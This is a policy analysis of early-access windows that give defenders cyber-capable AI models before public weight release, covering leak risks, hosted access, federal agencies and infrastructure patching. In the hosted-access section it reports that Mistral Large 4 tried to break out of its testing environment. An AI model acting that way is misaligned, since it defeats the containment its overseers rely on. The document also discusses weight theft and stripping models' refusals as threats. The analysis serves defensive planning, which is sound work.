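Shared contractors break the assumption that leaks are independent. If 50 recipients use the same contractor, and half of each recipient's 0.5 percent risk comes from that contractor's staff, the formula counts one source of risk 50 times. Counting it once lowers the estimated chance of a leak from 22 percent to about 12 percent. However, removing recipients doesn't reduce the risk from the contractor unless the developer removes all of the contractor's clients. The developer would do better to ask each recipient which outside firms could access the model, and keep those firms away from it.

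### Leaks from earlier restricted releases

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a copy on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but continued to give researchers access. Hobbyists soon ran the smaller versions on laptops. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to question how it had released the model. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

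A Mistral model leaked through an early-access customer. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and testers noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's products. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on January 31 that an employee of the customer had leaked an older model. Mistral didn't force the uploader to take it down, and Mensch suggested only that the uploader credit the company.

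Both cases show how easily weights can leak, but they provide little evidence of how much harm a leak would cause today. Neither model could find serious software flaws on its own, so attackers gained far less than they would from a 2026 model.

A Microsoft program is closer in purpose to a defensive window, although it shares information about flaws rather than weights. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has told selected security companies about flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. In 2012, after attack code for a Windows flaw leaked, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

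The program came under suspicion again in 2025. In May, a researcher at a contest demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. Microsoft issued patches on July 8, but attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaws the day before, and they later got around the patches. They broke into hundreds of systems, including some at the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Bloomberg reported on July 25 that Microsoft was investigating whether a member of the program had leaked the details. The timing is consistent with a leak, because members had received the details in the two weeks before the attempts began, but attackers could also have found the flaws themselves. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed a leak. In August, it stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government,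 including China.

If the suspicion is right, a program built for defenders gave attackers a head start, and the harm came within days. A leaked model could give attackers a head start on many flaws at once, though they would first have to find those flaws.

In the clearest 2026 case of unauthorized access to a restricted model, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported on April 21. Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for attacks. Anthropic has since revoked the group's access and reported no similar problems, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's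 state cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC.

The group got in through the environment of one of Anthropic's vendors, not through any of the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing. A developer that counts only the recipients on its published list would therefore underestimate *n*, which should also include its vendors. But the reports describe people using the model on somebody else's servers, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

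### When the weights are due out anyway

Leaking an open-weight model before its release should do less harm than leaking a closed model, because the public would soon have received the weights anyway. If publication is certain and the leaked file is the one that everybody will get, defenders lose only the remaining days of exclusive access. In a 30-day window, they lose five days if the leak happens on day 25 and 28 days if it happens on day 2. Mythos Preview had no planned publication date for its weights, so stolen copies would have stayed useful to attackers for months. All else being equal, the developer of an open-weight model can therefore accept a longer list of recipients than Anthropic could.

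But the developer may not be certain to publish. Thinking Machines, for example, says it will publish weights only if earlier stages of access support doing so, and a leak would make the weights public whatever those stages showed. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that evidence from the window would make the developer cancel the release, and that no equally capable open model would then appear until 120 days after the planned date. The average loss from a leak would be 12 days longer (10 percent of 120). If the loss would otherwise have been 15 days, that nearly doubles it.

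The version sent to recipients may also differ from the one the developer plans to publish. If it differs only in refusing less, the difference may matter little once users start removing the public version's refusals. *Public Safety*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report on open weights, cites researchers who removed the refusals from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

A leak would do more harm if the developer planned to weaken the model's dangerous abilities before publication. NTIA mentions this as a safeguard that may work, but warns that its effectiveness is poorly understood. A leaked early version that still had those abilities would give attackers something the public release would not. A developer could avoid this by giving recipients only the version it intends to publish, but it would then hear their criticism only after the model was finished.

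### A rule for adding a recipient

The expected cost of leaks is the chance of at least one leak, multiplied by the days that a leak would take from the window and by the harm that attackers would do on each of those days. Adding a recipient changes only the first quantity. With *n* recipients already on the list, the chance of a leak grows by *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*, which is the chance that the newcomer leaks and nobody else does. The developer should add the recipient when:

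benefit > added leak probability × days lost × harm per day

The benefit is the expected harm that the recipient's extra fixes would prevent. The harm per day should include only what attackers could not do with models they already have. If an equally capable open model is available, the harm per day is close to zero, but early access is also worth little.

Take the invented browser maker and utility from the earlier example, whose benefits were $30 million and $400,000. Suppose the list already has 50 recipients and every recipient has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking. A leak would come halfway through a 30-day window on average, costing 15 days, and attackers would do $20 million of extra harm a day. One more recipient adds 0.39 percentage points to the chance of a leak, so the expected cost of adding it is:

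0.0039 × 15 × $20 million ≈ $1.2 million

The browser maker passes easily and would still pass if the developer had underestimated the expected cost by a factor of 20. The utility fails, but this result is much less certain because the expected cost is only about three times the benefit, and none of the inputs is known that precisely. The rule works best for identifying recipients that clearly belong on the list or clearly don't.

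It can also mislead a developer that applies it to one candidate at a time. On a list of 300, the chance of a leak has already reached 78 percent, so adding the same utility would cost only about $330,000 more, and it would pass. Yet if all 300 were utilities with the same benefit, they would prevent $120 million of harm while their leaks would cost an expected $233 million. The developer therefore has to compare the total for the whole list with the totals for shorter lists, as well as test each addition.

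### Hosted access in place of the file

A recipient with hosted access can't leak weights that it never receives, and the developer can cut off an account that an intruder has taken over. If hosting reduced the utility's leak risk from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent, the expected cost of adding the utility would fall from $1.2 million to about $117,000, which is less than the $400,000 benefit. This assumes that a leak of hosted access would be as harmful as stolen weights, though it should usually be less harmful because the developer can end it.

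Hosting also suits small organizations that couldn't run a very large model themselves, and it leaves the developer to contain the model. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reports that Mistral Large 4 tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral said it had expected this and was able to prevent it. A recipient running the weights on its own network would need the staff and tools to prevent such attempts itself.

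A developer can cut off an intruder only if somebody notices the intruder. The group using Mythos Preview apparently had access for about two weeks before Bloomberg's report, which is as long as Z.ai held back GLM-5.3. If Anthropic's window had been the same length, the group could have used the model throughout it. Still, a few people using a hosted model through somebody else's account are much less dangerous than weights that anyone can download.

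A developer without its own servers may use a commercial host, which can also be breached. Fireworks, a US company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered a breach on October 6, 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a criminal group stole billing details and credentials from a limited number of customer accounts. On October 24, an intruder reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. Together, the two breaches exposed datasets and other AI-related data.

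Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. It later acknowledged that the breach had affected "incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. The phrase could mean partly trained weights. Neither breach involved an early access program, but a developer that sends weights to a commercial host adds that host, and any cloud providers it relies on, to its list of recipients. If the host reports an intrusion during the early access window, the developer shouldn't treat an initial finding that no models were accessed as final.

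People can also copy some of a hosted model's ability without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that six AI companies based in China had done this on a large scale to models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation is a serious problem for a company that wants to keep a model closed for years, but it matters less in a short window before open release. The copier has to collect answers and train a model, and the original may be free to download by the time the copy is ready. The host can also limit how much each recipient uses the model.

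Hosted access still has the drawbacks that Hugging Face's investigators ran into, though a host can reduce the refusals for vetted organizations, as Mistral did in October 2026.

### Mistral Large 4

On October 6, Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 to anyone through its servers and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Cybernews gave the release date as October 27. In the meantime, Mistral withheld the weights from everybody, but cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and public authorities could use the same model with lighter moderation and wider cyber abilities. Their advantage was narrower than that of Glasswing's partners, because anyone, including attackers, could use the moderated version.

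Mistral released the weights on October 29, two days after the reported date and 23 days after the preview began. It described the early testers only as governments and enterprises (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Named participants include the US contractor Booz Allen, which tested how well the model found flaws in source code, and news.at reports that partners such as Orange Cyberdefense get a specialized variant. But outsiders can't tell how many organizations had the less restricted version during the preview, or what Mistral required of them.

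The published model also differed from the preview, because Mistral had kept training it for three weeks, partly in response to feedback from testers. Mistral reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding in a command-line environment, rose from 28 to 41 percent. A defender that scanned its code with the October 6 version would have used a weaker coding model than the one attackers could download on October 29. The preview therefore gave defenders less than 23 days with the final model, and possibly none.

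It is less clear how much this mattered for finding flaws. Mistral claimed large gains in defensive security. However, it had reported 82 percent for the preview on a test of reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities, and Stanciuc gives 79 percent for the released model on what appears to be the same test. Better coding may not have made the model better at this work. A developer could settle the question by running both versions on the same code before publication, and could then tell recipients about any flaws that only the newer one finds.

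By Mistral's own measurements, the extra training raised the average refusal rate for malicious cyber requests from about 95 to 97 percent. Because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, this protects mainly against people who don't bother to do so.

The sequence shows that a developer can host a very large model for selected defenders and still publish it within a month. It is weaker evidence that defenders can repair much in that time. Mistral presented the restricted access as red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's dangers by attacking it or using it in attacks. Stanciuc reports that some customers also used the model to probe their own applications for weaknesses, but this doesn't show how many flaws were fixed before October 29.

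### Protecting copies that leave the developer

Some recipients will have good reason to hold the weights, perhaps because they handle secret data or need to retrain the model extensively. The best-known standard for protecting such copies comes from the US research institute RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels according to which attackers each level should be able to stop.

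| RAND level | Attackers the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers |

RAND wrote these levels for developers that want to keep weights secret indefinitely. It advises them to store the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Sending copies to 50 recipients increases both the number of systems and the number of people. The developer's own security may then not matter much, because a thief can choose the worst-protected copy. If the developer is at SL4 and one recipient is at SL2, the weights are effectively at SL2.

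Open weights need protection only for the few weeks before release, so a developer could reasonably accept a lower security level than for a closed model. SL3 seems a sensible minimum for recipients of the file, since insiders and criminals are the most likely sources of a public leak. Requiring SL4 would exclude most candidates just to deny foreign governments a few weeks' head start. SL4 might still be worth requiring for an exceptionally capable model, or if the developer might cancel the release. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would take at least five years, so no recipient could promise it today.

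A secured facility lets recipients work with the weights on machines that have no outside connection. This makes copying much harder, but recipients have to bring their code and data there. A browser maker may refuse to take its unreleased source code to somebody else's building, and a team that can only work on site will get through less code in 30 days. The facility would suit a small number of especially sensitive systems better than a search through thousands of products.

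Access logs record who opened the file or used the model, and when. Someone who reads them during the window can spot unusual behavior early enough to stop it. After a copy leaks, the logs can only help explain how it got out. The August federal framework's rules on logs and storage cover only closed models, so an open-weight developer would have to put such requirements in its own contracts.

A developer can also give each recipient a slightly different copy to trace a leaked file to its source. Mensch said that the model leaked in 2024 carried a watermark. The mark didn't deter the employee, who may not have known about it, and it couldn't undo the leak. Marks best deter recipients that would lose something, such as a contract or a place in the next window, if the developer identified them. They don't deter an outside thief, because they identify only the organization that lost the copy.

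Staggered admission gives the file to some recipients later than others. If the utility in the example received the weights only for the last six days of the window, a leak would shorten the window by three days on average instead of 15. Its chance of leaking would also fall to about 0.1 percent, assuming the risk rises evenly with time. The expected cost of adding the utility would drop from $1.2 million to roughly $47,000, so it would pass if six days still gave it an eighth of its original benefit.

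A utility could check its own settings in six days, but a supplier that had to write a patch would probably run out of time. Suppliers therefore have a stronger claim to the first days of the window, and many operators lose little by waiting until there are patches to install.

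## Federal agencies as first recipients

Executive Order 14409 allows federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. The August framework leaves out open models, so an open-weight developer can choose who receives its weights first and has to decide whether starting with the government would protect anyone. Three agencies are the main candidates. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models. The NSA assesses models' cyber abilities under the executive order and defends national security systems, which include the classified networks of the military and intelligence agencies. CISA defends civilian agencies and warns infrastructure operators about threats.

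### What each agency could do in 30 days

CAISI can compare a model with unreleased models from rival companies, which no developer can do by itself. NIST, its parent agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies can join the tests. The comparison would show an open-weight developer whether its model is ahead of what others have or are about to release. If it isn't, an early access window will add little. CAISI would have to keep rivals' results confidential, though, so the developer might get only a rough answer.

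CAISI doesn't repair software, so it needs the model only while it runs its tests. Hosted access would usually be enough, provided the host lets CAISI fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

The NSA can search code that the developer will never see, including the software on classified networks. It also spies on foreign hackers, so it may know which products they are studying and can search those first. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, points out that classified and disconnected networks can't call a commercial service and need models that run on their own hardware. Ondrejka is an executive at Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules he proposes. His technical point still holds, and it gives the NSA a better reason than CAISI or CISA has to ask for the weights instead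 of hosted access.

CISA can order civilian agencies to install patches. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that the federal government now requires agencies to fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days. CISA can also scan software that agencies wrote for themselves. The government can repair that software without waiting for a commercial supplier.

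CISA's warnings can help organizations that never receive the model. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at a November hearing that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July 2026 and sent staff to give briefings (MeriTalk, *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*). With early access, CISA could tell utilities which types of equipment to disconnect or watch before the weights are released. But it has no general power to make private operators follow such advice.

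### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI already has the arrangements it would need to test models early. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026, which gave the government pre-release access to models from five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

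NIST's announcement doesn't limit the tests to closed models, so CAISI could probably test an open-weight model on similar terms. The five companies with agreements don't include Thinking Machines or Mistral, so each would need its own. The agreements cover evaluation and research but don't commit anybody to fixing flaws in other people's software, so they are a good precedent for giving testers early access but offer little guidance on giving it to defenders.

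CAISI's findings have also had limited influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but reports that the agency was only peripherally involved when the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June. The safety documents for those models credit several vulnerabilities to the British testing institute and none to CAISI. The lack of credits is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because the agency may report its findings privately.

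Other defenders learn from CAISI's tests only if it can share the results. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while officials implemented the executive order. CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). An open-weight developer could reduce this problem by reserving the right to publish its own summary of CAISI's results.

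### CISA's two-month wait for Mythos

Anthropic briefed CISA on Claude Mythos Preview around its launch on April 7, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios found that by April 21 the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA still had no access. CISA did not get full access until about the second week of June, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

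CISA waited about nine weeks before it could use Mythos. If Mythos had been an open-weight model with a 30-day window before public release, attackers could have downloaded it a month before CISA could use it. With the same delay, CISA would also have missed all of Z.ai's two-week window for GLM-5.3 and Mistral's 23-day preview.

The reasons for the delay are unclear. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, during a dispute over safeguards on military use. But the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos anyway, so the dispute can't fully explain why a civilian agency went without it. Axios couldn't establish whether turmoil inside CISA had slowed the agency down. In April, the national cyber director was still negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. In June, agencies' technology leaders said they had no clear direction from the White House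 on how to get or use the model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*).

An open-weight developer on better terms with the government would avoid the first of these problems but could still face the others. It should therefore settle contracts, user accounts and a list of systems to scan with CISA before early access begins. Ondrejka suggests measuring how long an authorized defender takes to get the best available tool. The government does not track this, he writes, but a developer could ask each agency to rehearse the process with an existing model.

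CISA began using Mythos fairly soon after receiving it. In July, its Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests the security of government systems, was scanning government code with the model, according to *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Two of Reuters' sources said the team had already found many vulnerabilities. Reuters couldn't establish how much code the team had scanned or how serious the flaws were, and the report doesn't include the number of repairs. The report is evidence that CISA can use such a model to find flaws, but not that it can get them fixed within 30 days.

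Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber program to vetted federal, state and local agencies in late April. Approved agencies get versions of OpenAI's models with fewer guardrails. The company also held a workshop in Washington where officials from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies tried its latest model. If an agency has already passed OpenAI's vetting, an open-weight developer could save time by relying on some of that work.

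### Staff and money

CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees, or about a third of its workforce, since President Trump took office in January 2025, according to figures cited at the Senate hearing on November 19, 2026. That implies that somewhat more than 2,000 remain. Its chief AI officer left in 2025 and CISA had not replaced her by May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom at CISA to share threat information with. These losses could limit the value of giving CISA early access, because a warning about a flaw helps a utility only if somebody at CISA knows whom to call.

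CISA is hiring again. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that the agency has added more than 200 people in critical roles and expects to hire more than 400 others in the coming months. Even if they all join and nobody else leaves, CISA will probably remain several hundred people below its January 2025 level. New staff also need security clearances, and DiMolfetta's (2026) *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* reports that about 250 prospective hires were waiting for one in September. Anyone still waiting when an early-access window opens is unlikely to help before it closes.

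At the same time, the administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would shrink CISA. Axios reported in May that it would cut as much as $707 million and 766 jobs, while MeriTalk reported in November that it would cut $385 million and about 867 positions. MeriTalk lists work with outside organizations and infrastructure protection among the areas affected. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead the agency, told senators he would have to study its needs before asking for more money.

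Nobody has yet measured how much the staff losses have weakened CISA. In August, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to investigate (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Some experts doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts, so restoring its staff wouldn't guarantee that it could handle a model's findings.

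CAISI is tiny by comparison, with $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would double that, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million a year. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more at private companies. CAISI also lacks the computing power that large developers have for rigorous testing, according to a Georgetown University analyst quoted in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. A developer could lend it computing time for the window before public release, but CAISI would then depend on the company whose model it was judging.

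CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. The White House removed one director after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. The director of NIST has run the center since, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* said he would. The center has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters say closer ties to the White House could bring the center more prominence and money, while critics fear political interference with its findings. The immediate difficulty for a developer planning a 30-day window is that the officials who agree to a test may have changed jobs before it starts.

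### Whether the government should go first

The government's legal authority, secret knowledge of threats and secured facilities are each good reasons to include particular agencies among the first recipients, but none of them shows that the government should receive the weights before everyone else.

The government's authority to order repairs covers its own systems. Commercial suppliers write much of the software on those systems, so CISA often can't order agencies to install a patch until a supplier has written one. If suppliers get the model 30 days after CISA does, CISA's orders may have to wait for their patches. This authority is most useful when CISA and the suppliers search for vulnerabilities at the same time.

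Classified intelligence could help the developer decide which defenders get early access. If the NSA knows that foreign hackers are studying a particular make of router, it could advise the developer to include the manufacturer. The NSA wouldn't need to have the model first to do this, but it would have to talk to the developer before early access begins and might have to declassify the warning.

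Secured facilities make an agency a safer place to keep the weights than most companies, but they don't rule out theft. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. An agency that needs only hosted access should not receive the weights, however good its facilities are.

Making other defenders wait leaves less time to patch flaws before the weights are public. Suppose a developer is willing to delay publication by 45 days, and a software supplier takes two weeks to write a patch, the average that Anthropic reported for serious flaws. If everyone starts on day 1, the supplier can find a flaw that day and publish the patch on day 15, which leaves users 30 days to install it. If federal agencies have the weights to themselves for the first 30 days, the supplier starts on day 31 and publishes the patch on day 45, so users have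 no time to install it before the weights are released.

The federal agencies' head start could reasonably be much shorter. CAISI could spend a few days checking whether the model is dangerous enough to need a window for defenders before public release, and the developer could use the result to decide how long that window should be. The NSA and CISA could then begin defensive work on the same day as the suppliers. If the agencies turned out to be slow, no one else would lose time waiting for them.

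### Whether the NSA might keep flaws secret

The NSA defends American systems and also breaks into foreign ones to collect intelligence. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyberattacks. Both organizations can exploit a software flaw that the supplier doesn't know about, until the supplier issues a patch. If the NSA receives a model that finds such flaws, the agency has a reason to keep some of them secret.

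The best-known example is a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA exploited with a tool called EternalBlue. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning the tool had been stolen, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry malware to hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals.

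The US government decides whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published a charter for it in November 2017. When an agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, it is supposed to submit the flaw for review and recommend either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat that circulates the submission. Representatives of ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board, including the Defense Department, the CIA, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury.

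The charter sets out the review in steps:

1. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
2. They have five business days to say whether they agree with the recommendation.
3. If they disagree, they have seven business days to discuss it before it goes to the board, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government should inform the supplier within seven business days where possible.

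The reviewers consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence, military operations or law enforcement. They also consider the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. If they keep a flaw secret, they have to reconsider that decision every year.

This process gives defensive agencies a say, but it is too slow for a short window. An uncontested disclosure can take 13 business days, more than half of a 30-day window. A contested one can take 20 business days, plus the wait for the board, which normally meets once a month. The supplier might learn of the flaw only after attackers have the weights.

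The process may also have trouble handling the number of flaws a model can find. The government has said it disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but not how many it kept secret. If the NSA found even one percent as many serious flaws as Project Glasswing's partners had by May, it would have about 100 to submit.

Outsiders can't easily check how the government applies the rules. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. The charter also exempts some flaws from the normal review, including those whose disclosure is restricted by agreements with private partners. An early access contract with a broad confidentiality clause could create such a restriction. The developer should therefore state in the contract that recipients may report flaws to suppliers, and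 preferably require them to do so within a few days.

Publishing the weights should weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. Once anyone can download the model, others can use it to find the same flaws, so a secret flaw becomes less valuable to the NSA and more dangerous to American users. Reviewers applying the charter's test of likely rediscovery should favor disclosure more often than they would for flaws found with a closed model. They may still disagree about a flaw that the NSA could exploit for several weeks before the release, or for longer against targets that patch slowly.

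The NSA may refuse a contract that requires it to report every software flaw it finds. The developer also couldn't check compliance if the agency ran the weights on a classified network, and the NSA would probably be unwilling to do secret work on a server where the developer could read its requests. Giving software suppliers access on the same day as the NSA avoids some of this difficulty, because a supplier may find the same flaws itself and can start patching them without waiting for the government to decide whether to disclose them.

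## Infrastructure operators, from large banks to small water utilities

Suppliers write most patches, but the organizations that run power grids, hospitals, banks and water systems have to install them. Some of these operators can do far more for themselves than others. A large bank employs thousands of programmers and has its own security teams and data centers. A small town's water utility buys its equipment, may share a computer technician with the town hall, and may have no security staff.

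### What each operator could do in 30 days

| Operator | What it could do with 30 days of early access | What only its suppliers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Find and repair flaws in programs it wrote; rehearse attacks on a copy of its network | Patch its operating systems, databases and cloud services |
| Grid operator | Search its own software; close routes from its offices to its control rooms | Patch controllers and control software |
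| Small water utility | Change default passwords; take equipment off the internet | Patch controllers and remote-access software, and often install the patches |
| Rural hospital | Find exposed machines; move old devices to a separate network | Patch medical devices and the patient-record system |
| Community bank | Check staff accounts, email settings and outside connections | Patch the core banking system, which the supplier often runs |

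A large bank resembles a software supplier because it wrote many of the programs it depends on. It can find a flaw in them, fix it and install the fix without waiting for another company. But it would have to test any change to a payment system carefully, so it would probably fix only its most serious flaws in 30 days.

A grid operator has security staff and computing too, but it bought most of its important machines from other companies. It could use a model to look for ways an attacker could get from an infected office laptop to the control room, and then close them. It would have more trouble fixing flaws in the firewalls between the two. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls use. A grid operator whose firewall runs OpenBSD depends on OpenBSD's maintainers and the firewall's manufacturer for the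 patch.

Most of the steps the three small operators could take themselves involve passwords, accounts and internet connections. A person with a checklist or a model already on sale can check these, so the operators don't need an unreleased model for this work. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA said the attackers had probably exploited poor password security and a direct connection to the internet.

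This lowers the benefit of giving small operators early access. In the earlier example, early access increased the share of flaws the invented utility fixed by 20 percentage points, which was worth $400,000. If the utility's existing tools would find nearly all the same flaws and early access added only five points, the benefit would be $100,000. That is less than the $117,000 expected cost of a leak under hosted access, so the utility would fail the test even without holding the weights.

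### Small operators' staff, budgets and unpatched systems

Most American utilities are small. According to the consulting firm Accenture (2026), more than 97 percent of US water, electric and gas utilities, over 50,000 organizations, have annual revenue below $100 million. That limit includes some fairly substantial companies, so the figure is little help in estimating how many utilities have only a few employees.

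The best official figures on water systems cover the larger ones. In May 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of a federal law on risk assessments and emergency plans. Some had kept default passwords, and some let all employees share one login. The law covers only systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and most community water systems serve fewer.

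In 2024, the EPA's inspector general scanned 1,062 drinking water systems from outside their networks, each serving at least 50,000 people. It found critical or high-risk flaws in 97 of them, which serve about 27 million people. Utilities this large are far more likely to have IT staff than a village utility is. The true number of systems with serious flaws is probably higher, because an outside scan misses flaws that aren't visible from the internet.

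The Water Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, surveyed 606 people at utilities in 2021. More than a third said their utility spent less than 1 percent of its budget on the security of its office computers. Only about three in ten said their utility had identified all the networked devices in its control systems. A utility that hasn't done this can't tell whether a newly announced flaw affects it. The survey was voluntary and is now five years old, so these shares are only a rough guide.

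Hospitals have a similar problem with old equipment. In a 2023 report by the Department of Health and Human Services, 96 percent of the hospitals analyzed said they were running end-of-life operating systems or software with known vulnerabilities, including on medical devices. This was true of hospitals of all sizes, but a large hospital is more likely to have someone who can isolate an old scanner from the rest of the network.

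Community banks are usually in a better position than other small operators. Federal and state examiners review their security, and federal regulators can examine the companies that run their core banking systems. Each of those companies serves hundreds of banks, which makes it a much stronger candidate for early access than any one of its customers.

On July 30, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers were already disrupting the control equipment of water and wastewater utilities, citing reports from 27 of them in at least seven states, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (2026). By October 20, Accenture was citing attacks on more than 100 water systems in over a dozen states. The two figures may count different things, but neither suggests that small utilities are too obscure to be attacked.

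### Why control systems are patched slowly

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical machinery. At a water plant, for example, a controller reads the level in a tank and starts or stops a pump. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that such systems run plants for decades, and that known flaws can go unfixed for years because operators often can't take the equipment offline to patch it. Hitachi (2026), which makes control systems, also says its customers find patching difficult partly because they need to avoid long shutdowns.

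A patch for a controller usually goes through these steps:

1. The supplier writes the patch and tests it on each version of the hardware that it still supports.
2. The operator, or the contractor that built the system, tests it on spare equipment to make sure that the controller still responds correctly and on time.
3. The operator waits for a planned shutdown, or moves the work to a backup machine.
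4. A technician installs the patch, sometimes by driving to a remote pumping station, and keeps the old version ready in case something goes wrong.

A large grid operator has spare equipment and engineers to test a patch before installing it. A small water utility may own only the controller that is running its pumps, so it would have to test the patch on the system that supplies the town's water.

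The rules for the North American grid allow this slowness. The mandatory standard CIP-007 gives operators of the more important control systems 35 days to evaluate a new security patch, then another 35 days to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk another way. If a supplier published a patch on day 15 of a 30-day early access window, a grid operator could comply and still not have installed it by day 85, 55 days after the weights became public.

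Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, so a supplier of control systems should send customers instructions for protecting the equipment either before it sends the patch or at the same time. The instructions might be to block a particular kind of network message or disconnect a remote-access device. An operator can often do this within days, without stopping the plant.

Some weaknesses have no patch. Many controllers use Modbus, a communication method from 1979 that in its ordinary form cannot check who sent a command, so anyone who can reach the controller over the network can give it orders. Replacing the equipment could take years, so operators have to limit who can reach it. A model might help a grid operator find forgotten connections in a complicated network, but a utility with three pumping stations would probably get more from a visit by a competent technician.

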